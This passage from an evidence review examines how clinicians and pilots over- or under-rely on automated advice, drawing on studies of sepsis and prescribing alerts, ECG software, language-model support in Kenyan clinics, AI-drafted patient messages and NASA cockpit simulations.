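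Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have the same problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a widely available model that repeatedly updates its estimate of a patient's risk. Of the patients it flagged at some point in their hospital stay, 14.5% developed sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, only about 4% of the positive ones were right, or 24 false positives for every true one. The second figure is closer to what clinicians would experience if every positive prediction produced an alert.

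At a hospital in Qatar, alerts flagged 34.3% of children for possible sepsis, but only 5.9% had a confirmed case, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026). The alerts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, so staff would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Yet doctors suspected sepsis in only 1.8% of the children, which suggests a better alert could have helped them. American hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

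Clinicians do accept some kinds of alert. In one intensive-care study in the review by Poly and colleagues, they overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. People who dismissed every message without reading it would not produce such a difference. (In another intensive-care study, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts about older patients, so the topic alone doesn't explain the high acceptance.)

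But low accuracy can't explain every high override rate. In the first of those intensive-care studies, clinicians overrode 97% of alerts about doses and 97% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined to be appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dose overrides.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is an even clearer exception. It examined 4,120 alerts about patients whose kidneys might not tolerate a drug. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly overrode more than half of all the alerts, which is underreliance.

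The experiment fits the accuracy explanation fairly well. The software was set up so that half of its alerts were right, and the researchers had described it as highly accurate. In Seoul, 7% of the reviewed alerts were right. Students who had used the Seoul system for a month would probably have become much more skeptical.

### Does the alert come too late?

In most of the laboratory studies described earlier, participants receive advice before making their final decision, while a prescribing alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug. Doctors may reject alerts because they have already made up their minds.

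The prescribing experiment is evidence against a simple version of this idea. Its alerts also appeared only after students had entered the order, and the students obeyed most of the false ones anyway. But they were working from a list of medicines someone else had requested, so they had less reason to defend an order than a doctor who has examined the patient and chosen the treatment.

Alerts that interrupt doctors can also change what they do. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes clinics that first ran a sinus infection alert silently, recording when it would have appeared, and then made it visible. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Supportive care, which the alert should not have affected, hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment probably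 does not explain the rise. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of alerts that prompt staff to help patients stop smoking, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not.

A patient's history with a drug matters far more than the interruption. According to *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept a drug-interaction alert were only 3% as high if the patient had received the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found a similar pattern with alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The published counts allow a more revealing comparison:

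| Had the patient taken such a painkiller before? | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,412 | 845 | 60% |
| No | 949 | 37 | 4% |

Doctors were 15 times as likely to override an alert when the patient had used the drugs before, even though both groups involved the same kind of alert at the same kind of moment. They may have been reluctant to reverse an established treatment, and they may also have reasonably concluded that the patient had tolerated it. These explanations are difficult to separate because a renewal follows both an earlier decision to prescribe and evidence of how the patient responded. Past use is strong evidence against an allergy, but weaker evidence against harm that builds up slowly, such as kidney damage.

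Doctors starting a new treatment accepted 96% of the genetic-test alerts, a higher rate than the students' for either true or false alerts. The test makes each alert specific to the patient, so the doctors' trust may well be reasonable. But if the software had misread some of the test results, doctors who accepted alerts this readily might not have noticed.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after seeing many that were false or unimportant. It differs from correctly rejecting false alerts because it also leads people to dismiss true ones. The students in the experiment are very unlikely to have developed it, since the software was set up to show each of them only six alerts.

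In the outpatient kidney study, doctors who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts over three years overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 doctors who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue may explain the difference, but overriding alerts could also lead to more of them. A doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug may see the same alert at every renewal, while a doctor who switches to another drug won't. Doctors with many kidney patients may also know more about when an exception is safe.

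In Birmingham, the best sign of fatigue is that the override rate barely varied. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. If prescribers had considered each alert on its merits, we would expect them to accept noticeably more of the serious alerts, and more of those about drugs the patient had no record of receiving. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. It was apparently not automatic for every kind of message, because the override rate for all interruptive alerts at the hospital was lower, at 81.3%.

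Long use alone doesn't seem to cause alert fatigue. Doctors overrode 40% of the painkiller alerts based on patients' genes in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, with no significant trend. These alerts were rare, at a few hundred a year, and specific to the patient, which suggests that fatigue depends more on the number of poor alerts than on how long doctors have used the system.

Nurses face a similar problem with alarms from devices that continuously monitor patients on hospital wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of these alarms, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff who received many false alarms sometimes ignored warnings that a patient could be deteriorating, and some deliberately switched alarms off.

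The strongest test is to remove the bad alerts and see how doctors respond to the rest. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, describes a multicenter randomized trial with 9,887 intensive-care patients. The hospitals limited drug-interaction warnings to those highly relevant in intensive care. Patients then received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and had shorter stays in intensive care. Staff also monitored the remaining high-risk combinations properly more often.

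The irrelevant alerts must have been distracting doctors from the important ones or making them pay less attention to all alerts. This result is hard to explain if doctors judged each alert separately, because removing the irrelevant alerts would then not have changed their response to the relevant ones. Timing can't explain it either, since the remaining warnings still came after the doctor had chosen a drug.

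We can't tell from the trial whether that inattention came from exhaustion or was a sensible use of time. If only one alert in 25 is right, a busy doctor could reasonably decide not to read each one carefully, and would read more of them once a larger share were right. In either case, the remedy is to remove the poor alerts. The improvement in the trial was modest, though, and patients still received most of the risky combinations. Doctors probably chose some of these deliberately after weighing the danger.

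### Trust in an alert that never appears

A doctor can override nearly every alert and still rely heavily on the system by assuming that an order is safe if no alert appears. An override log can't show this reliance because it records only alerts. In a Seoul study, doctors placed 374,133 medication orders, and about 10.5% triggered an alert. The log doesn't show how carefully doctors checked the other 335,000 or so.

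In the prescribing experiment, students missed 49% of the dangerous drugs when they knew that the software was not checking and 78% when they believed that it was. Much of that increase probably came from students trusting the software when it did not flag a drug, but false alerts may also have contributed. Whenever the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, it raised a false alert about another one, and a student who removed that other drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Cases in which the software missed the danger and raised no alert would have separated the two effects, but Lyell and colleagues did not include any.

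Hospitals could measure this kind of reliance during accidental failures. If the software stopped checking for drug interactions for a week without anyone noticing, researchers could compare the number of dangerous orders with the number during an announced outage, when doctors knew they had to check for themselves.

Clinicians with alert fatigue could easily also rely too much on the absence of an alert. A clinician who finds alerts annoying may think the system is oversensitive, and so feel especially confident when it gives none.

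### Uncorrected heart readings

Computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, provide better evidence of doctors deferring to computers in practice. Most modern ECG machines produce a suggested diagnosis with the tracing, and a doctor is supposed to confirm or correct it. Unlike a prescribing alert, the suggestion is an answer to the doctor's question and appears before the doctor has decided anything.

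Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied 988 primary care patients in a region of southern Sweden whose ECGs had led the computer to diagnose atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, abnormal heart rhythms that doctors often treat with blood thinners. Experts reread the ECGs and found that the computer was wrong about 89 patients. The clinic doctor's interpretation was on record for 77 of these, and in 36 cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake.

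Twelve patients began taking blood thinners they didn't need. None had a major bleed, according to their records, and five later received a correct diagnosis. The clinic doctor consulted a cardiologist in nine cases, and the mistake was corrected in all nine.

Lindow and colleagues compare their results with two earlier hospital studies, by Bogun and colleagues in 2004 and by Hwan Bae and colleagues.

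| Study | Setting | Computer diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, reports that the uncorrected mistakes in the study by Bogun and colleagues led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10% of cases. The computers in the other two studies were wrong equally often, but the primary care doctors left about three times the share of mistakes uncorrected. This fits the laboratory finding that less expert readers follow wrong advice more often, though the hospitals also used different software.

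Some of these doctors would have misread the tracing without the computer. In an experiment by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues describe, trainee doctors interpreted ECGs that the computer had misread. They were wrong 43% of the time without the computer's diagnosis and 52% of the time with it. If the Swedish doctors were similar, the computer caused only a minority of their 36 errors. The comparison is rough, because trainees who were wrong on their own did not necessarily make the same mistake as the computer.

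In another experiment, Hillson and colleagues gave primary care physicians simulated cases that included two ECGs with a wrong computer diagnosis. Only 24% of the physicians corrected one mistake, and 10% corrected the other. Doctors in Sweden did better with real patients, correcting 53% of the computer's mistakes. Two ECGs are too few to establish that the problem is smaller in practice than in the laboratory, since Hillson and colleagues may have chosen difficult ones.

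One reason doctors defer to ECG software but not to prescribing alerts is that the software is more accurate. A Swedish doctor who accepted every software diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter would have been right 91% of the time, while a doctor in Seoul who obeyed every reviewed alert would have been right 7% of the time. Another reason is that the software's mistakes are harder to detect. A doctor can often dismiss an allergy alert by noticing that the patient already takes the drug, but some of the Swedish misreadings were difficult to spot even on close inspection. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier experiments, found that automation bias in single tasks typically involved diagnosis and advice that was hard to verify. The ECG studies can't separate the effects of accuracy and difficulty of checking, because the software differs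 from prescribing alerts in both respects.

ECG software can also mislead doctors by missing a disease. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the computer had labeled their heart rhythm normal. In another case, the computer missed atrial fibrillation in a 71-year-old man at a routine checkup, and he was told to come back in a year. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Lindow and colleagues reread only tracings that the computer had labeled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they could not count missed cases among the roughly 12,000 other patients who had an ECG at the same clinics.

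## Do clinicians over-rely on language-model advice in working clinics?

A language model can comment on a whole consultation, from the questions a clinician asked to the drug they chose, so it can make more kinds of mistakes than a tool that only reads heart rhythms. The best evidence on how clinicians respond comes from a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there followed unsafe advice at rates similar to those in laboratory experiments. But unsafe advice was rare, and they failed to follow good advice far more often than they followed unsafe advice.

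### Planted errors in a diagnostic exercise

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a laboratory study of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians access to the model's original recommendations and the other half access to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

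Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with the original recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered ones.

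The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If the errors harmed performance only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the drop on the cases with errors was about 40 points among those who consulted it, which is within the range Dratsch and colleagues found among radiologists.

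Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent overreliance, but it cannot show whether training reduced it.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to the language model GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the three possible results:

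- Green: a tick, meaning the model raised no concerns.
- Yellow: a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, for example, and an unnecessary antibiotic might too. Clinicians must read a red alert but do not have to follow it.

This arrangement resembles an experiment that records participants' answers before showing them advice. The clinician writes a record, the model's output conflicts with it, and the clinician either changes the record or leaves it alone.

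*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to AI Consult, while 51 others used the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians then reviewed 1,000 outputs that had produced red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% combined. They rated 40 outputs neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of encounters, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. A flow diagram in the trial report gives the counts needed to compare how clinicians responded to safe and unsafe advice.

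| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

The last row is the closest match in these clinics to a laboratory measure of overreliance. Clinicians fully followed 9 of the 42 unsafe outputs (21%) and at least partly followed 25 (60%). The figures differ so much because one output can contain several recommendations, and a clinician who partly followed it may have taken only the harmless ones. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists adopted about 35% of wrong recommendations, which falls between the two figures.

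With only 42 cases, the true rate of full adherence to unsafe alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 36%. The alert also may not have caused every change, since a clinician may have been about to revise the notes anyway.

Clinicians showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe. They rejected unsafe advice outright 40% of the time and safe advice 22% of the time, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce. But they fully followed both kinds at almost the same rate.

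The panel also judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to be unjustified, nearly all because the clinician followed the advice too little. It approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, 86 of the 573 to follow it partly, and 18 of the 232 to ignore it. So 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved rejecting at least some of the advice. In at least 188 of these, the clinician ignored advice that the panel considered safe, whereas clinicians followed some or all of an unsafe output in at most 25 cases.

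The panel may have been too strict. It objected to 85% of the decisions to follow only part of the advice, though a clinician may have good reasons for leaving out part of a long recommendation. The patient may be unable to afford another test, or may have explained something that the clinician didn't record. Korom and colleagues mention that early versions of the software raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting all of them would have changed the clinics' documentation too drastically. Still, unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to excuse most of the 214 outright rejections that the panel considered unjustified.

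These figures cover red alerts only. If the software showed a green tick for a dangerous plan and the tick reassured the clinician, the review would not have found the case.

### What happened to the patients

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool's effect was probably between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

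The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is a good reason not to give the 0.77 much weight. The adjustment was sensible because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw percentages would be misleading.

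Overreliance could have harmed patients without affecting this result. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, between 35% and 45% of visits initially produced a red alert. If 40% did so in the trial, clinicians in the AI group would have seen red alerts for about 1,900 patients. At the rates the panel found, about 80 of those alerts would have been unsafe, and clinicians would have at least partly followed about 47 of them. Even if one in ten of those decisions led to treatment failure, they would account for only about five of the group's 102 failures. The trial could not have detected a difference that small, and a modest benefit elsewhere would have offset it.

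An independent review attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the trial to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 encounters rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the software let clinicians copy suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Patients with a fever received appropriate antibiotics about as often in both groups.

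### Did clinicians prefer harmful advice?

The results of a study of AI Consult's previous version seem more alarming. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get the model's comments. Trained physicians compared the notes from before the advice, the advice and the final record.

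They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of them fully (22%) and 42 partly (37%), and did not act on the other 48 (42%). This split is almost the same as for the unsafe red alerts. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians at least partly followed 58% of harmful outputs and acted on 22% of beneficial advice, and conclude that harmful guidance was much more likely to influence them. If this is right, clinicians would have done better by choosing at random which advice to follow.

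But the two percentages measure different things. Clinicians were counted as following beneficial advice when they made a change that reduced a risk in their original notes. They could be counted as following harmful advice without changing anything, if the advice supported a mistake they had already made.

A clinician who pressed the button but never read the response could still appear to follow the AI's harmful advice much more often than its beneficial advice. If 67 of the 115 harmful outputs approved a mistake already in the notes and the other 48 suggested a new one, the final records would match 67 harmful outputs, or 58%, and the clinician would have acted on none of the beneficial advice.

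This probably explains much of the contrast. The researchers audited the 37 harmful outputs that raised major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Many of the ratings were also debatable, and a single evaluator had contributed 10 of the 37. An endorsement can still cause harm, because an unsure clinician might otherwise have checked the plan, but the researchers can't tell from the records how often that happened.

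The red alerts in the later trial largely avoid this problem. They appear when the model flags a problem in the notes, so a clinician normally has to change something to follow one. The 42 unsafe alerts are therefore better evidence of overreliance than the 115 harmful outputs.

The evidence that clinicians under-relied on the first version is more straightforward. They changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 consultations (62%), and in 362 of those the advice was beneficial. In a parallel study of the clinicians' experiences, Agweyu and colleagues report that some had lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not suit local conditions, for example when it suggested a drug that was unavailable.

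### Encouraging clinicians to respond

Penda's managers thought it was a problem that clinicians ignored good advice. In January 2025 they replaced the button with the automatic green, yellow and red results, then worked to persuade clinicians to use them. Korom and colleagues, who include employees of Penda and of OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to the new version. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

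The benefit grew after an initial period, once Penda introduced what the researchers call active deployment, a set of measures to help clinicians understand the tool and to win their support for it. Korom and colleagues consider these measures essential to the results, which is plausible given how much advice clinicians had ignored before. However, Penda was still improving the software during the initial period, so better alerts may account for some of the increase.

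The share of visits in the AI group that initially produced a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. The researchers think clinicians learned from the alerts and began to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid triggering an alert. The difference matters little for a missing temperature reading, since the clinician has to take the patient's temperature either way, but it might matter for a missing detail of the patient's history.

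Encouraging people to follow alerts should increase overreliance as well as reduce underreliance, unless it also makes them better at telling good advice from bad. In the later trial this trade looks favorable, because the panel found 22 safe alerts for every unsafe one. If clinicians had followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have acted on 42 unsafe recommendations and missed no good ones. That would be an improvement unless a typical unsafe alert did many times more damage than a typical safe alert prevented. The same policy would be a bad one for the medication alerts in Seoul, where only 7% of the reviewed alerts were right.

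Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is weak reassurance, because the panel later found that clinicians had at least partly followed 25 unsafe alerts out of 1,000 reviewed, and staff probably would not have recognized most of these as incidents.

### An emergency department where use collapsed

Clinicians can over-rely on a tool's advice only if they open it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision aid built from several language models, in a busy emergency department. One of two parallel units had the tool and the other worked as usual, with 1,138 patients across both. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically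 appropriate, but clinicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Doctors also became less likely to open SHAKED as a shift went on, with the odds falling by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) for each additional hour at work. Because the 28% applies to the odds rather than the probability, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a 42% chance an hour later, 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

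Yesil attributes lower use later in a shift to fatigue, but doctors may also have more patients waiting then, or be seeing patients whose diagnosis they have already settled. They did not stop using the tool for everything, since the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Use may also have declined over the four weeks because doctors had satisfied their curiosity, rather than because they were tired of the tool.

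The result still complicates a laboratory prediction. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made participants give the AI's estimates more weight. But those estimates were already on the screen, so using them took no extra time. Emergency doctors had to open SHAKED and read its answer, so those in a hurry could save time by skipping it. The experiment may well show how rushed people treat advice in front of them, but be a poor guide to whether they will look for it.

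The experiment by Qazi and colleagues has a similar limitation, because a single 75-minute session can't show how often physicians will use a tool once it is no longer new. About 70% of their physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. The figure in the SHAKED study was similar at the start (68%) but fell to 30% by the end.

Use can also rise over time. At Penda, clinicians pressed the button in 46.8% of consultations during the three-month study in 2024, and the rate rose at nearly all the clinics. By September, it had reached 80.6% at the clinic with the highest rate.

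The fall in use of SHAKED also doesn't prove underreliance. A doctor who already knows what to do doesn't need the tool, and patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department whether or not their unit had it. The study provides even less evidence about overreliance, because if only one output in 100 was inappropriate, doctors had very few opportunities to follow bad advice.

### Drafting replies to patients

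Many American patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft replies that a clinician can edit, send or discard. Researchers have studied these drafts both in simulation and in live use.

In their simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The errors were either factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). All but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*).

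Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) left the drafts unedited. Some must therefore have edited a draft without fixing its mistake.

Clinicians using live systems appear to show the opposite of over-reliance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and almost always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises the same concern about time, based on a study of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system.

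The live adoption rate doesn't show that doctors are more careful with real patients than in simulations, because it covers all drafts, most of which may be harmless, while the simulation measured what happened to drafts that were wrong. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an earlier study in which 7% of drafts would have been unsafe to send as they were. At that rate, 70 of every 1,000 drafts would be unsafe. If doctors used 200 of the 1,000, the adoption rate would be 20% whether those 200 included all 70 unsafe drafts or none of them.

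Equally careless doctors could also send very different numbers of bad messages in the two settings. In the simulation, four of the 18 drafts were wrong, or 222 per 1,000. If doctors send 40% of those unedited, that is 89 per 1,000. In the live example, doctors who chose 200 of every 1,000 drafts at random would pick about 14 unsafe ones. If they also sent 40% of those unedited, that would be about six per 1,000, over 90% fewer than in the simulation.

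Real doctors are selective about which drafts they use. They probably discard the obviously wrong ones, so the remaining errors look plausible and are harder to catch. Doctors who rarely see a bad draft may also read less carefully than volunteers who have just found several. Either effect could raise the share of errors that doctors miss above the 40% in this example.

A health system could measure this directly, because its software can store both the model's draft and the doctor's final reply. Reviewers would mark the errors in a random sample of the drafts doctors used, without seeing the replies, and then check which errors remained in the replies.

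## Did simulator findings about pilots hold up in airline operations?

In one simulator experiment, nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Records from real flights also show pilots relying too heavily on automation, but mostly by failing to monitor it rather than by following wrong advice. They also show pilots disobeying a collision-warning system.

### The engine-fire simulation

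The best-known result comes from a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared three kinds of checklist using twelve two-pilot crews from one airline, with four crews for each kind. One checklist was on paper. The second was on a screen, and pilots touched each item to confirm it. The third checked most items itself and marked them complete.

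On the last flight, a fire warning lit up for nine seconds just after takeoff. Both engines had lost power, the right one far more than the left, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

Each group had only four crews, so those percentages represent one crew and three crews. If the checklists made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time.

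Retellings also make the experiment sound simpler than it was. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. But the crews faced a brief warning, two damaged engines and no other sign of fire, so they had to interpret more than a bad instruction. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suggest that an automatic checklist encourages crews to look at the checklist instead of the aircraft's systems. They make the same criticism of performing steps from memory, which involves no computer.

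Airlines still had a good reason to want electronic checklists. Dismukes reports in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* that a forgotten procedural step was pivotal in five of the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which investigators found crew error. Boorman (2001) lists errors that electronic checklists are designed to catch, such as losing one's place after an interruption or confirming an item that isn't complete. The simulation tested how crews handled a confusing emergency, so it can't show whether these everyday benefits outweigh the harm.

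### Students who missed what the computer missed

*Automation* reports a larger experiment, in which Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to a gauge or a map point. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

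Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

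The aid therefore caused both omission and commission errors but improved performance overall. It added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the other 12. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, the aid would increase the total number of correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events.

Lenient scoring on the six unannounced events makes the students without the aid look unusually good. Any response to those events counted as noticing them, even pressing the wrong button, while an ordinary event required the correct response. But both groups were scored this way, so the gap between 41% and 3% is still good evidence of an effect.

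These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. People can apparently rely on an aid too much even while underestimating its reliability, perhaps because checking it takes attention away from other tasks.

### Pilots who remembered evidence that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. During simulated flights, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterward that the warning alone was not enough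 to diagnose a fire.

The pilots themselves said that without other signs of fire it would be safer to leave the engine running. This weakens the argument that they were right to shut it down because an aircraft can usually fly safely with one engine off, while an uncontrolled fire may destroy it.

Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although the simulator had shown none. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the computer anyway. Phantom memory complicates this distinction because a pilot who has one might be sure they checked the evidence and found that it agreed.

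Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced of these pilots made more omission errors, the reverse of the pattern in most of the radiology experiments. The difference may be because experienced radiologists had learned their skills without AI, whereas experienced glass-cockpit pilots had spent years with systems that seldom failed.

Pilots do respond to conflicting information when they notice it. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, they took longer over such cases and checked more instruments, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses. This supports the prediction from the pathology experiment that time pressure increases reliance, although the pilots overlooked relevant information rather than giving the computer's advice more weight.

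### What pilots report from real flights

Pilots in the United States can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Jacobson and Mosier studied such reports and found that when equipment went wrong, pilots tended to describe checking one instrument against another before diagnosing the problem (Mosier summarizes the results). The pilots in the engine-fire experiment failed to make this kind of check.

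The contrast is hard to interpret. Pilots may well be more careful when the danger is real. But the reports are the pilots' own accounts, and a pilot who falsely remembered seeing confirming evidence would sincerely describe a careful diagnosis. Pilots who never noticed that the computer had misled them would have nothing to report.

Mosier, Skitka and Korte (1994) examined reports to the NASA system in which pilots seemed to have relied too much on automation. In 77% of them, the likely failure was in vigilance. These failures resemble the omission errors in the student experiment, but reporting was voluntary, so the number of flights with similar unreported failures is unknown.

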